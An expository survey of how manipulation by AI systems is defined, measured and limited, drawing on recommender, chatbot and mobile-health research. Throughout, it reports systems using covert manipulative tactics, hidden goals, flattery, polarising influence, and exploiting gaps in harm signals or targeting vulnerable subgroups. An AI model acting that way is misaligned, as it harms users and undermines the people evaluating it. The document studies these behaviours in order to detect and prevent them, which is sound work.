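*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to define manipulation and finds that they draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive exists if a path runs from a decision through someone's state of mind to the reward. This method correctly flags a video recommender that can lure people into a long series because they dislike leaving things unfinished. It can miss a language model that learned manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages, because its training objective did not reward influence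 over readers. It also flags a mathematics tutor, even though the tutor's whole purpose is to change what pupils believe. The method also depends on someone drawing the diagram, and a trained network may not separate beliefs from preferences as the diagram does.

A system may never act on an incentive, so some definitions also require *intent*. Carroll and colleagues use the word to mean that a system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective, without implying that it has a mind. One way to check for intent is to change what the influence achieves and see whether the system adapts. This test would detect intent in the polarising recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated, which used its tactic on partisan users but not on centrists, whom the tactic did not affect. But engineers cannot change how real people react, and they can seldom identify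 a plan by inspecting a neural network.

Requiring intent also leaves out much of the harm that exploration does. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that does something covert and harmful while following an exploratory policy, and observe that it seems to have done so "accidentally". That may be a good reason not to call the act manipulation, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the person affected.

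*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, most people whose assistant had a hidden goal gave no sign of suspecting it, so this test would have flagged the assistant. But asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes, and even the system's designers may not know what it does.

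Being aware of the influence may also give little protection. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants felt more influenced by an AI that used their personal context than by one that did not, but the personalised influence still changed their behaviour. Their opinion of the AI neither improved nor worsened. Checking for lies doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes.

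Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of *harm* by Richens and others, under which an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the action, and people disagree about what "better off" means.

### Manipulative tactics and their effects

A more practical approach is to count manipulative tactics in a system's replies. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether such counts predict how the replies affect people. They ran experiments on public policy, investing and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal such as winning support for a policy. The researchers either told the model to use manipulative tactics or gave it only the goal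 and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

In the policy conversations, a second language model checked replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. But how often people changed their beliefs, signed a petition or gave up part of their bonus for a cause did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while maligning other groups correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the first model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

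Akbulut and colleagues call the tactics a *process harm*, meaning that they are harmful in themselves because they bypass a person's reasoning. Evaluators can measure process harm fairly directly, before release, by counting the tactics. The count is a poor guide to *outcome harm*, the damage that follows, so they have to measure that separately. Results from one setting also don't carry over reliably to another. The model had its largest effects in investing and its smallest in health, and results from India usually differed from those in the other two countries. It used more tactics in simulated conversations than with real people.

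### Comparison with a trusted course

Measuring outcome harm requires some idea of how people would have changed without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way for a company to estimate this before it releases a recommender:

1. Train a model on records of what people saw and what they chose. The model infers their preferences from the choices, on the assumption that people are more likely to choose what they value more.
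2. Let the model play the users while the new recommender serves them, and track how their preferences move.
3. Compare this movement with "safe shifts", changes that the designers have decided to trust.

They suggest two trusted courses. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, which they call natural, preferences move as they would if a recommender picked items at random. The distance from a trusted course is

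D = sum over t of E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·vₜ].

xₜ describes the item the user picks at step t, uₜ the user's preferences at that step, and vₜ the preferences they would have had on the trusted course. The product of xₜ with uₜ or vₜ is the item's value to a user with those preferences. If the user values an item at 8 but would have valued it at 3 on the trusted course, that step adds 5 to the distance D. D is large when a recommender serves items that the user likes now but would not have liked on the trusted course.

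The same comparison can serve as a penalty. Carroll and colleagues rewarded the recommender for an item's value to the current user, plus its value under the preferences the user started with and under those the user would have on the natural course. They tested this on simulated users who adjust their preferences towards what they expect to see. The table gives the total value over a session, and the sums differ slightly because of rounding.

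| Recommender | Value to current self | Value to starting self | Value to self on natural course | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender pleased its users most, but with items they would have valued at slightly below zero under their initial preferences. A company that looked only at engagement would have chosen this recommender, but the comparison flags it. The penalty brought preferences much closer to the trusted courses. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of nearly 30%.

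These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a company would not have. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model to estimate the scores instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the ordinary one. The estimates were fairly close for the penalised recommender but much too high for the ordinary one. For one ordinary long-horizon recommender, the estimated value to the self on the natural course was 1.48 but the true value was −1.83, so a company that required only a positive score would have approved it.

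### The dispute over what is natural

A random recommender is meant to approximate having no recommender. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform would be a better comparison. Each could lead to a different judgement of the same system. They also ask what to conclude if people would have become more polarised on their own.

Whether an agent appears to have crossed a social limit can depend on the baseline used for comparison. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, random articles polarised people, so an agent that polarised them to the same degree would appear to have no polarising effect when compared with a random recommender. A chronological feed can also be a flawed baseline, because on X the algorithm had already influenced the chronological feeds of people who had used it.

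*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a baseline to remove an agent's incentive to influence people. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify what that part should be like and deliberate interference can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. The baseline is the natural course of the delicate part. The agent calculates its reward as if the delicate part had followed that course, so it gains nothing by changing it.

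In a toy problem, the agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent that calculates its rewards as if the person will stay put takes the long path. But when Farquhar and colleagues made this second agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then chose the short path.

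Removing the incentive makes exploration safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines in the news-site simulation by Krueger and colleagues: preferences under a random recommender, preferences that moved by a fixed rule, and preferences that did not change. All three reduced the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw.

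*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on both the speed and the total amount of departure from a baseline. The total matters because a shift of one point a day would satisfy a daily limit of two points but still reach 30 points in a month. The paper acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and context. For preferences that nobody can observe, it suggests comparing the choices people make in a fixed situation instead. For example, a company could offer users and non-users the same twenty articles every month and see whether the two groups' choices diverge.

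### The person's own judgement

Asking people what they want avoids having to choose a baseline for them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. If someone asks for five hours and spends forty, comparing the two reveals a problem that their clicks alone would not. The company could also ask users afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This works for harms that people come to recognise, such as a message they regret sending, but not for false beliefs they still hold.

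A person's earlier answer about what they want is not always better than their later one. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks for fast food. She may simply have changed her mind. But if the assistant has learned that users are more satisfied when it soothes their worries about health, it may have caused the change. They also imagine Charlie, who still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he begins using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that follows his original preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have begun to question them without it.

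Repeating the question may not produce an answer independent of the system's influence. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one each time the company updates its record of his preferences. A long-standing user's "before" answer may already be a product of the system.

The 2024 paper compares eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. Each can allow unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

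| Whose judgement counts | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | Bad preferences become permanent, or the later self suffers |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system cannot help anyone improve on that course, and harmful influence is still possible |
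| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often the system can do nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system cannot make longer plans |
| One version of the person that the designer considers right | The designer's values decide the matter |
| Every version the person could become | One dissenting version can block all action |

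The last rule requires that

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ,

where θ is a state of mind the person could reach, EU_θ(π) is how much a person in that state would value the results of the system's policy, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The rule protects Bob, because his original self rates being shown conspiracy theories far below being left alone. It would also stop a chatbot from helping someone give up gambling if a version of them that still wants to gamble would prefer no help.

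How a person's views changed may therefore be more informative than which views came first. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those that lead to well-formed views, from changes that a system might be right to ignore. An evaluator could detect some one-sided persuasion by asking what information the person considered and whether they had seen the case against their new opinion. But someone given a careful selection of true facts may sincerely say they thought the matter through.

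### Stopping and waiting

A reversal test checks whether people recover after they stop using the system. The experimenter assigns some people to use it and others not to, then measures both groups at the end of the treatment and again after a break. If the groups differ by E₁ at the end of the treatment and by E₂ after the break, then E₂/E₁ is the share of the effect that remains. The comparison group is necessary because people also change for other reasons.

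For political persuasion, the test is fairly reassuring, since most of the effect of a single conversation disappears. But the result depends on when the second measurement is taken. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, about 1% would have been left after five months. In the team's next study, 14% remained after five to ten months. The experiments were different, but the comparison suggests that a rapid early recovery may slow down, so several follow-ups are better than one.

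The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues applied part of this test to established users of AI assistants. It could not show that they returned to an earlier state, because nobody had measured them before they began using the assistants.

How to classify Bob also depends on whether he can return to his original state of mind. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, he returns as soon as the system does nothing, so he is not in a social fatal state, however much his original self would object to the influence. But a system rewarded for his current ratings has no incentive to stop influencing him.

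The 2024 paper also analyses people who can change once and never change back. It proves that a system which adds up ratings as people give them has an incentive to cause such a change if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person's average rating is higher in the long run. Suppose the system loses 100 points once by causing the change and then gains one point at every step. It recovers the loss after 100 steps, and the gain continues for as long as the person uses the system because they cannot change back.

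A reversal test can wrongly flag lasting improvements, such as learning to read, and miss irreversible actions that people took because of a belief that has since faded. Taking away a chatbot can cause grief, as it did for Replika's users, so a measurement made the next day may reflect the effects of withdrawal rather than use. The test can also detect an irreversible harm only after someone has suffered it.

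### Harm that is rare or concentrated

Even a reliable test can miss a harm that affects only a small share of users. Suppose a developer tries a chatbot on 10,000 users and finds no serious harm. The developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a trial of this size would still find no cases 5% of the time. Among 500 million users, that rate would mean 150,000 people harmed. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million test users with no cases.

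This calculation assumes that the test users resemble later ones and that the developer notices every case. If the developer notices only one case in ten, the limit rises to 3 in 1,000, or 1.5 million people. Sharma and colleagues, for example, searched 1.5 million conversations for users who had adopted value judgements that were not really their own, and found none. The same formula would put the rate below two in a million. But their method could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, so they do not treat the result as evidence that such cases are absent.

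Many harms also occur without the system. If 15 in 10,000 users would have a mental health crisis during the test anyway, a chatbot that raises the rate by a quarter adds fewer than four cases per 10,000. The developer would need nearly 190,000 users for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 187,500 more people in crisis.

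Concentrated harm can even make a version look better. Suppose 98% of users approve of 70% of replies under both versions. The other 2% also approve of 70% when the chatbot is candid, but of 95% when it manipulates them. The manipulative version's average is

0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 95% = 70.5%,

so it wins by half a percentage point. A larger test makes this worse. With about 130,000 users for each version, it has an 80% chance of finding that the manipulative version is significantly better. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target a group of this size, so the example is not far-fetched.

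*Subgroup analysis* compares the versions separately for different kinds of people. With 10,000 users per version, about 200 in each group belong to the 2%, and a rise in their approval from 70% to 95% is far too large to be chance. But a routine report would list them as the people who benefited most, so the analyst has to treat an unusually large gain as a reason to read their conversations.

Analysts also have to decide which groups to examine. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The rate was also higher among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant or dependent on it. Searching every group creates false alarms, because at the usual 5% significance level about five in a hundred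 comparisons will look significant by chance. Analysts can limit false alarms by choosing the groups in advance and confirming any finding with new users.

Some of the people harmed will share no characteristic that the company has recorded. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that even an A/B test with unlimited data generally cannot reveal how many people a change harms, because nobody experiences both versions at once. If half of users do well under each version, the new one may have harmed nobody, or it may have harmed half of all users and helped the other half. The test only gives a range for the share of users harmed, and information about users narrows that range.

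In the following invented example, each group makes up half of all users. "Harmed" means a person would have done well under version A but does badly under version B.

| Group | Do well under A | Do well under B | Fewest harmed by B | Most harmed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 90% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Established users | 10% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| All users | 50% | 50% | 5% | 15% |

The smallest share of users that B could have harmed is the drop from A to B in the share who do well, or zero if there is no drop. The largest is the share who do well under A or the share who do badly under B, whichever is smaller. Without separating the two groups, the analyst could say only that B harmed between 0% and 50% of users. Separating them narrows the range to between 5% and 15%, although the average effect is still zero.

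This method can find only the harm that its outcome measures. If the outcome is approval, the manipulated 2% still appear to benefit. An *independent welfare measure* tracks something that isn't part of the agent's reward and doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the agent. For the health app, that could be whether people with serious symptoms saw a doctor in time. If 90% normally do so but only half of the misled 2% do, the average falls from 90% to 89.2%. This small drop correctly indicates harm, and the drop among the 2%, from 90% to 50%, is unmistakable.

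Such measures need a long follow-up if the damage takes time to appear. A two-week test of the health app would end a week before the first symptoms got worse. The company could keep a random group on the old version for a year and track everyone assigned to either version, including those who leave. Leaving people out can hide much of the harm. If 2% of users are harmed, and 40% of them answer the final survey while 80% of everyone else does, the harm rate among respondents will be about 1%.

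### Combining the tests

Each test misses different cases, so an evaluator has to combine several. The table matches the tests to the five reasons why nothing marks a social fatal state.

| Why the harm is unmarked | Tests to combine | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| It can raise the reward | Independent welfare measures and subgroup analysis | Harms that nobody thought to measure |
| It may be hidden in someone's mind | Regular choices from a fixed menu, compared with those of non-users | Changes that do not affect these choices |
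| It may appear late | Long follow-up and repeated reversal tests | Harm to people who start using the system during the wait |
| It can build up in small steps | A limit on total departure from a baseline, and comparisons of longer and shorter use | Harm that the baseline also causes |
| It can change the person who judges it | The person's judgement before, after and following a break, together with independent measures | Influence that began before the first question |

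Evaluators should apply every row separately to the groups most at risk, because the average may hide the result. For the health app, the combination would probably work, because almost everyone agrees that a person with a serious illness should see a doctor. For Bob, the tests could show that the system changed his beliefs and that he returns to his earlier ones when it stops. If he did not return to them, the tests could not settle whether Bob as he was before the change or Bob as he is now should decide if it was a harm.

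## Ways to limit exploration on people

Tests for a social fatal state usually detect a harm only after someone has suffered it. A designer can reduce the number of people harmed by letting the agent learn from old records or simulated users, restricting what it may try, or changing what it gains from influencing people. Most of these methods come from work on machines or company revenue, and they differ in how much the designer must already know about the danger.

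### Learning before contact

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how much reward a new policy would have earned, using only records collected under an old one. A standard method gives extra weight to people whom the old policy happened to treat as the new one would:

estimated reward = (1/n) × sum over i of [π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / pᵢ] × rᵢ.

Here n is the number of people in the records, rᵢ is the reward from person i, pᵢ is the probability with which the old policy chose the action that person received, and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the new policy would choose the same action. Suppose the health app sent message B to a random 1,000 of its 10,000 users, and 500 of them approved. The analyst can estimate the approval rate if everyone got B without sending any more messages. She divides each reward by 0.1, so that it counts ten times, and gets 10 × 500 / 10,000 = 0.5.

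The estimate becomes erratic when the old policy rarely chose an action. If the app had sent B with a probability of 0.001, each thumbs-up for B would count 1,000 times. If it had never sent B, there would be no records of how people react to it. The developers of Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, started from records with this gap. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), an earlier study had tracked the brushing of 32 people for 28 days without sending them any messages.

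Off-policy evaluation doesn't require a description of the danger, but it only measures harm that somebody recorded. If the records contain only ratings, the app's false reassurance keeps its 70% approval and looks like the best message. If the company later learns which users saw a doctor in time, it can use that as the reward and re-evaluate every message from the old records, without a new experiment.

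Simulated users let an agent try actions that no record contains. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated people who choose partly by habit and partly by planning, and who can drift from brief to prolonged use of social media. When the recommender pursued only engagement, the users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up overusing it. The researchers added a second module, which earned a point when a user avoided content and lost one for prolonged use. This reduced overuse, but many users eventually left. When both modules learned from every interaction, balanced use became more stable.

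This worked because the researchers had decided in advance which simulated states were healthy and which were harmful. They acknowledge relying on synthetic data and a simplified model of the user.

Evidence on how well simulated users match real ones is mixed. Sales pitches that El and Zou tested in 2025 did about equally well with simulated and real customers. But in the 2026 experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used more manipulative tactics with simulated people than with real ones, and a simulated bargainer built by Lewis and colleagues walked away from deals less readily than real people did.

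A simulation that matches real users well on average can also miss rare reactions. If 2% of real users are gameable and the simulation contains only typical users, the agent will look safe in every simulated test, but it can learn to exploit the 2% once it trains on real ratings.

### A floor under the reward

A company can also let the agent explore on real users but limit how much reward it may lose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a manager who wants to test new versions of a website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any time. They require that, for every number of users t,

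total expected reward after t users ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where μ₀ is the average reward of the existing policy and α is the share the company is willing to lose.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the option that an optimistic bandit would try. It then estimates the total reward using the low end of the plausible range for each option whose average is unknown. If this estimate stays above the floor, the agent tries the option. Otherwise it uses the existing policy, which earns more than the floor requires and so builds up a reserve for later trials. Wu and colleagues prove that this caution adds a limited amount to the regret. Building up the whole reserve before exploring is simpler but multiplies the regret.

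If a chatbot's existing policy gets a reward of 0.6 per chat and α is 0.1, the floor is 0.54 per chat, or 540 after 1,000 chats. Each chat changes the reserve by its reward minus 0.54.

| Type of reply | Average reward | Change in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 0.6 | +0.06 |
| Complete failure | 0 | −0.54 |
| Honest but unwelcome | 0.3 | −0.24 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | +0.36 |

The agent knows nothing about flattery at first, so it must allow for a reward of zero. It takes nine ordinary chats to make up for one such failure, so the agent waits for nine before trying flattery. It remains cautious until it has enough data to be confident that flattery earns more than 0.54. After that, the floor never stops it from flattering. Each flattering chat adds six times as much surplus as an ordinary one, and the agent can use that surplus for riskier trials. The floor does restrict honest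 replies that people dislike, because each one uses up the surplus from four ordinary chats.

The only information about danger the algorithm needs is how much lost reward the company can tolerate. This makes sense when bad trials lower the reward. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), for example, addresses the risk that poor recommendations drive customers away. But the floor applies to total reward, so a loss of 60 points in 1,000 chats could mean that 100 people got nothing of value.

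The reserve is also harder to manage when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the existing policy may not immediately rebuild the reserve in such cases. For example, a chatbot that has annoyed someone may still get poor ratings for a while after it goes back to its old manner.

### A separate signal for harm

Constrained reinforcement learning, as described earlier, keeps the expected total of a separate cost signal below a limit, here called the budget d. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose an algorithm called SOOPER that applies this limit during learning as well as afterwards. Before each action, the agent checks whether

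cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d.

Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a once and then following a backup policy. It adds a penalty for situations the agent cannot yet predict well. If the sum reaches d, the backup policy acts instead. As in the turbine scheme of Hans and colleagues, the agent considers a single risky step followed by a retreat, but here the reward does not have to reflect the danger.

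The designer must supply a cost for every step, a budget and a backup policy that is already safe. Wendl and colleagues prove that, given these inputs and some technical assumptions, the agent stays within its budget throughout learning with high probability. Experiments in simulation and on real hardware supported this.

SOOPER's pessimism covers uncertainty about how the environment will respond, but not the possibility that the cost signal is wrong. If nobody assigns a cost to user dependence, only the penalty for unfamiliar situations can restrain the chatbot, and that penalty shrinks as the chatbot learns to predict its users.

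SOOPER also trains the agent in a learned simulation, where a run ends whenever the backup policy would take over. This encourages the agent to find good policies that do not need the backup. But if the harm signal has gaps, the agent may learn to cause harms that the signal misses, just as the booking chatbot talked people out of their trips after a filter removed its lies.

Even a correct signal can trigger the backup too late. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) analyses the failures of an agent that balances a pole on a cart, with a pretrained safety policy as its backup. In this task, all the mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken control. The best safety policy allowed no mistakes in three training runs, while the worst allowed more than 25. The paper suggests training the safety policy further during exploration. For a chatbot, that would mean practising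 on people who are already close to harm.

Setting the permitted risk to zero does not guarantee safety. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), a neural network estimates the probability that each action will lead to failure, and the agent avoids actions whose estimated probability is above a set threshold. Some failures still occurred with the threshold at zero, mainly because the network made errors early in its training.

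### Limits based on users' flags

Recommenders already receive one signal of unwanted content when users press "Report" or "Do not recommend". De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, use these flags to limit unwanted recommendations with a method called *conformal risk control*. The recommender gives each video a score and removes those below a threshold λ. To set λ, the company takes past data from n users and chooses the lowest value for which

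[n / (n + 1)] × R(λ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α.

R(λ) is the average share of recommended videos that these users flagged, and α is now the permitted share. With 999 users and α at 1%, R(λ) can be at most about 0.9%, which leaves a small margin for the limited data. If new users resemble the earlier ones, the expected share of flagged videos will then be no more than 1%, whatever model produced the scores.

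Removing videos can leave too few to show, so De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos the user has already seen and not flagged. In their test on data from Kuaishou, this initially broke the guarantee, because people sometimes flag a video only on the second viewing. They restored the guarantee by repeating only videos that the user had watched for some time on the first viewing. They warn that repeating old videos could have side effects, such as more polarisation.

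Users can define harm for the designer by flagging videos, but few do so often. In a month of data, only about 29% of the sampled users gave any negative feedback, and more than 95% of those flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the videos they saw. Viewing time is a poor substitute for flags, because people watched similar proportions of flagged and unflagged videos. If users flag only one unwanted video in ten, a 1% limit on flagged videos allows 10% of all videos shown to be unwanted.

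The guarantee is also an average over users. A limit of 1% would allow one person in a hundred to see nothing but unwanted videos. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user who has given enough feedback.

They also assume that what a user finds unwanted stays the same. Bob, a user in an example from Carroll and colleagues, might flag conspiracy theories at first but would stop once he had become a conspiracy theorist. The measured risk would then fall because the recommender had changed him.

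### Removing the reward for influence

The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues don't require a measure of how harmful an influence is, only a list of the delicate states that the agent should gain nothing by changing. In the earlier example of two visits to the health app, message B made users more anxious and so raised their ratings on the second visit. If the designer names anxiety as delicate, the causal diagram has two paths from the message to the reward:

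message → rating now → reward

message –✕→ user's anxiety → later rating → reward

The cross marks the arrow that the method removes from the agent's calculation, although the message can still make people anxious in reality. In the original calculation, B's return was 1.22 and A's was 1.14. With the arrow removed, the agent assumes that users stay as calm as before, so B earns 0.5 on both visits, for a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the agent chooses A.

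The designer must know which states are delicate, what affects them and how they would have developed naturally. The designer must also remove any indirect route to those states, such as when a message changes how often people open the app and frequent use makes them anxious. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally cannot measure these path-specific effects over more than one step. The designer has to estimate them with a model of the user, so errors in simulated users affect this method too.

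If the designer forgets to list a harm, the agent keeps its incentive to cause it. Even a complete list may not be enough. In the flattery example, removing the path through dependence stops the agent from gaining from a dependent user's perfect ratings. But a flattering reply still earns 0.9 immediately, compared with 0.6 for a candid one, so the agent keeps flattering, and each flattering reply still has a 5% chance of making the user dependent. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the content that most interests someone also happens to radicalise them.

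Making a recommender more accurate can have the same kind of side effect. Farquhar and colleagues retested context swapping, which rotates recommenders among groups of users, in the simulated news site built by Krueger and colleagues. Swapping slowed the change in readers' interests at first. But it also made the recommender more accurate, so readers saw more of what they already liked, and their interests eventually changed more than before.

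The method also removes useful influence. A tutor's reward might depend on this path:

lesson → pupil's knowledge → later test score → reward.

If the designer treats knowledge as delicate, the tutor gets no reward for teaching. It would then choose a game the pupil enjoys now over a harder lesson that improves the test score. A film recommender doesn't need a reward for changing political beliefs, because that isn't its job, but a health app has to change beliefs when it persuades someone that a symptom is serious. To remove the incentive for false reassurance without losing this benefit, the designer would need a way to check whether what the app tells people is true.

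### Mobile-health trials

Some agents already explore on people under close supervision, in trials of apps that encourage healthy habits. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes one such trial for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, the agent decides whether to send a suggestion to be active. Its reward depends on how many steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes. If sensors indicate that the person may be driving, the agent sends nothing.

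The researchers used data from an earlier study of 37 adults, in which the app sent suggestions at random with a probability of 0.3, to set the agent's starting estimates and build a simulation for testing it. *Did we personalize?* (2023) reports that in the later trial, 91 users had a week of suggestions with fixed probabilities before the learning algorithm took over.

Too many suggestions can tire people or teach them to ignore the app. HeartSteps represents this burden by a number called *dosage*:

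new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, or + 0 if it has not.

If the agent sends a suggestion at every opportunity, the dosage climbs towards 20. When the suggestions stop, the dosage halves in just under three days. The agent estimates how much another suggestion at the current dosage would reduce future activity. It then calculates the probability that the immediate benefit exceeds this reduction, and sends the suggestion with that probability.

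The designers kept the probability of sending between 0.1 and 0.8. At five decisions a day, a person who is always available gets between 0.5 and 4 suggestions a day on average. The designers set these limits mainly to keep the agent learning and to make the data useful for later analysis, since extreme probabilities would make off-policy evaluation unreliable. The lower limit burdens participants, who keep receiving some suggestions even if the agent has learned that these don't work. Such a minimum may be acceptable for a reminder to walk, but it would be wrong for a message that might be a dangerous lie.

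Oralytics works in a similar way. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients recruited from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient used a toothbrush with sensors for 70 days, and the agent decided twice a day whether to send them a prompt. The agent updated its policy once a week using data from all the patients.

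The reward was brushing quality minus penalties for burdening the person. One penalty applied to a prompt if the person had been brushing well and had recently received many prompts. Another applied if the number of recent prompts passed a set limit, however well the person brushed. The penalties represent how much a prompt weakens the effect of future prompts, so they would not account for a prompt that worked but made someone anxious about their teeth.

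Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, describe how they supervised their trial. They first ran a pilot with 10 people, then recruited for the main trial gradually. Staff checked every day how many prompts each participant had received and contacted the engineers if the number was too high or too low. Software also sorted problems by severity. It emailed the engineers immediately about red problems, which put participants or essential data at risk, and yellow problems, which stopped the agent from learning or personalising properly. Green problems were only recorded for later analysis.

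The team also decided in advance what the system would do when something broke.

| Problem | Fallback | Use in the main trial |
|---|---|---|
| The app cannot get new instructions | Follow the last 70-day schedule it received | Two outages, affecting 23 and 24 people |
| The agent cannot produce a schedule | Send each prompt with a probability of 0.5 | Three database failures, affecting one to five people each |
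| Data are missing or faulty | Store them but do not learn from them | Two series of failures, affecting one person at a time |

By spring 2024, the agent had caused no red alerts. Staff did notice on the dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. Another part of the system had stopped waiting for the agent's response and sent out blank schedules. Engineers fixed the problem the next working day.

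The researchers also checked whether the agent had learned anything. They simulated the trial 500 times as if prompts made no difference in a given situation, then compared the agent's estimates in those simulations with its estimates in the real trial. It had learned that prompts helped people who brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before, at least in the evening. In a similar morning case, the apparent benefit was probably due to chance. This check is useful outside dentistry too, because an agent that acts on a chance pattern exposes people to a trial without gaining anything from it.

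These safeguards suit actions whose effects are mild and measurable. The toothbrush records how well someone brushes whether or not they like the app, and a person wrote or approved every type of prompt. When Oralytics breaks down, it can decide at random whether to send a reminder, because neither sending nor withholding one does much harm. A chatbot that chose at random between candour and flattery would soon make people dependent. The alerts cover technical faults and the number of prompts, so a similar system for chatbots would not flag a well-formed, highly rated falsehood.

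### Staged release and stopping rules

A staged release gives a new version to a small group first and enlarges the group only if nothing goes wrong. The pilot and gradual recruitment in Oralytics followed this pattern. A staged release protects people only if each stage lasts longer than the harm takes to appear.

The harm from the health app's false reassurance takes three weeks to appear. The reassurance could reach 1,000 people by the end of the first week, 10,000 by the end of the second and 100,000 by the end of the third, and every stage would look successful.

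A *cap on exposure* limits how many people the agent may experiment on, or how often it may experiment on one person. A per-person cap has to cover all experiments together, because a user in fifteen experiments that each allow four risky messages could receive sixty.

A *stopping rule* states in advance what result will end the trial. Suppose a version seriously harms one user in 1,000, and the company will stop at the third confirmed case. The expected number of people exposed before it stops is roughly

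k / (p × q) + N × D,

where k is the number of cases needed, p is the rate of harm and q is the share of cases that the company notices. N is the number of new users per day, and D is the delay in days before harm appears. With a delay of 21 days, the formula gives these results:

| New users per day | Cases noticed | People exposed | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All | 24,000 | 24 |
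| 1,000 | One in ten | 51,000 | 51 |
| 100 | All | 5,100 | 5 |
| 100 | One in ten | 32,100 | 32 |

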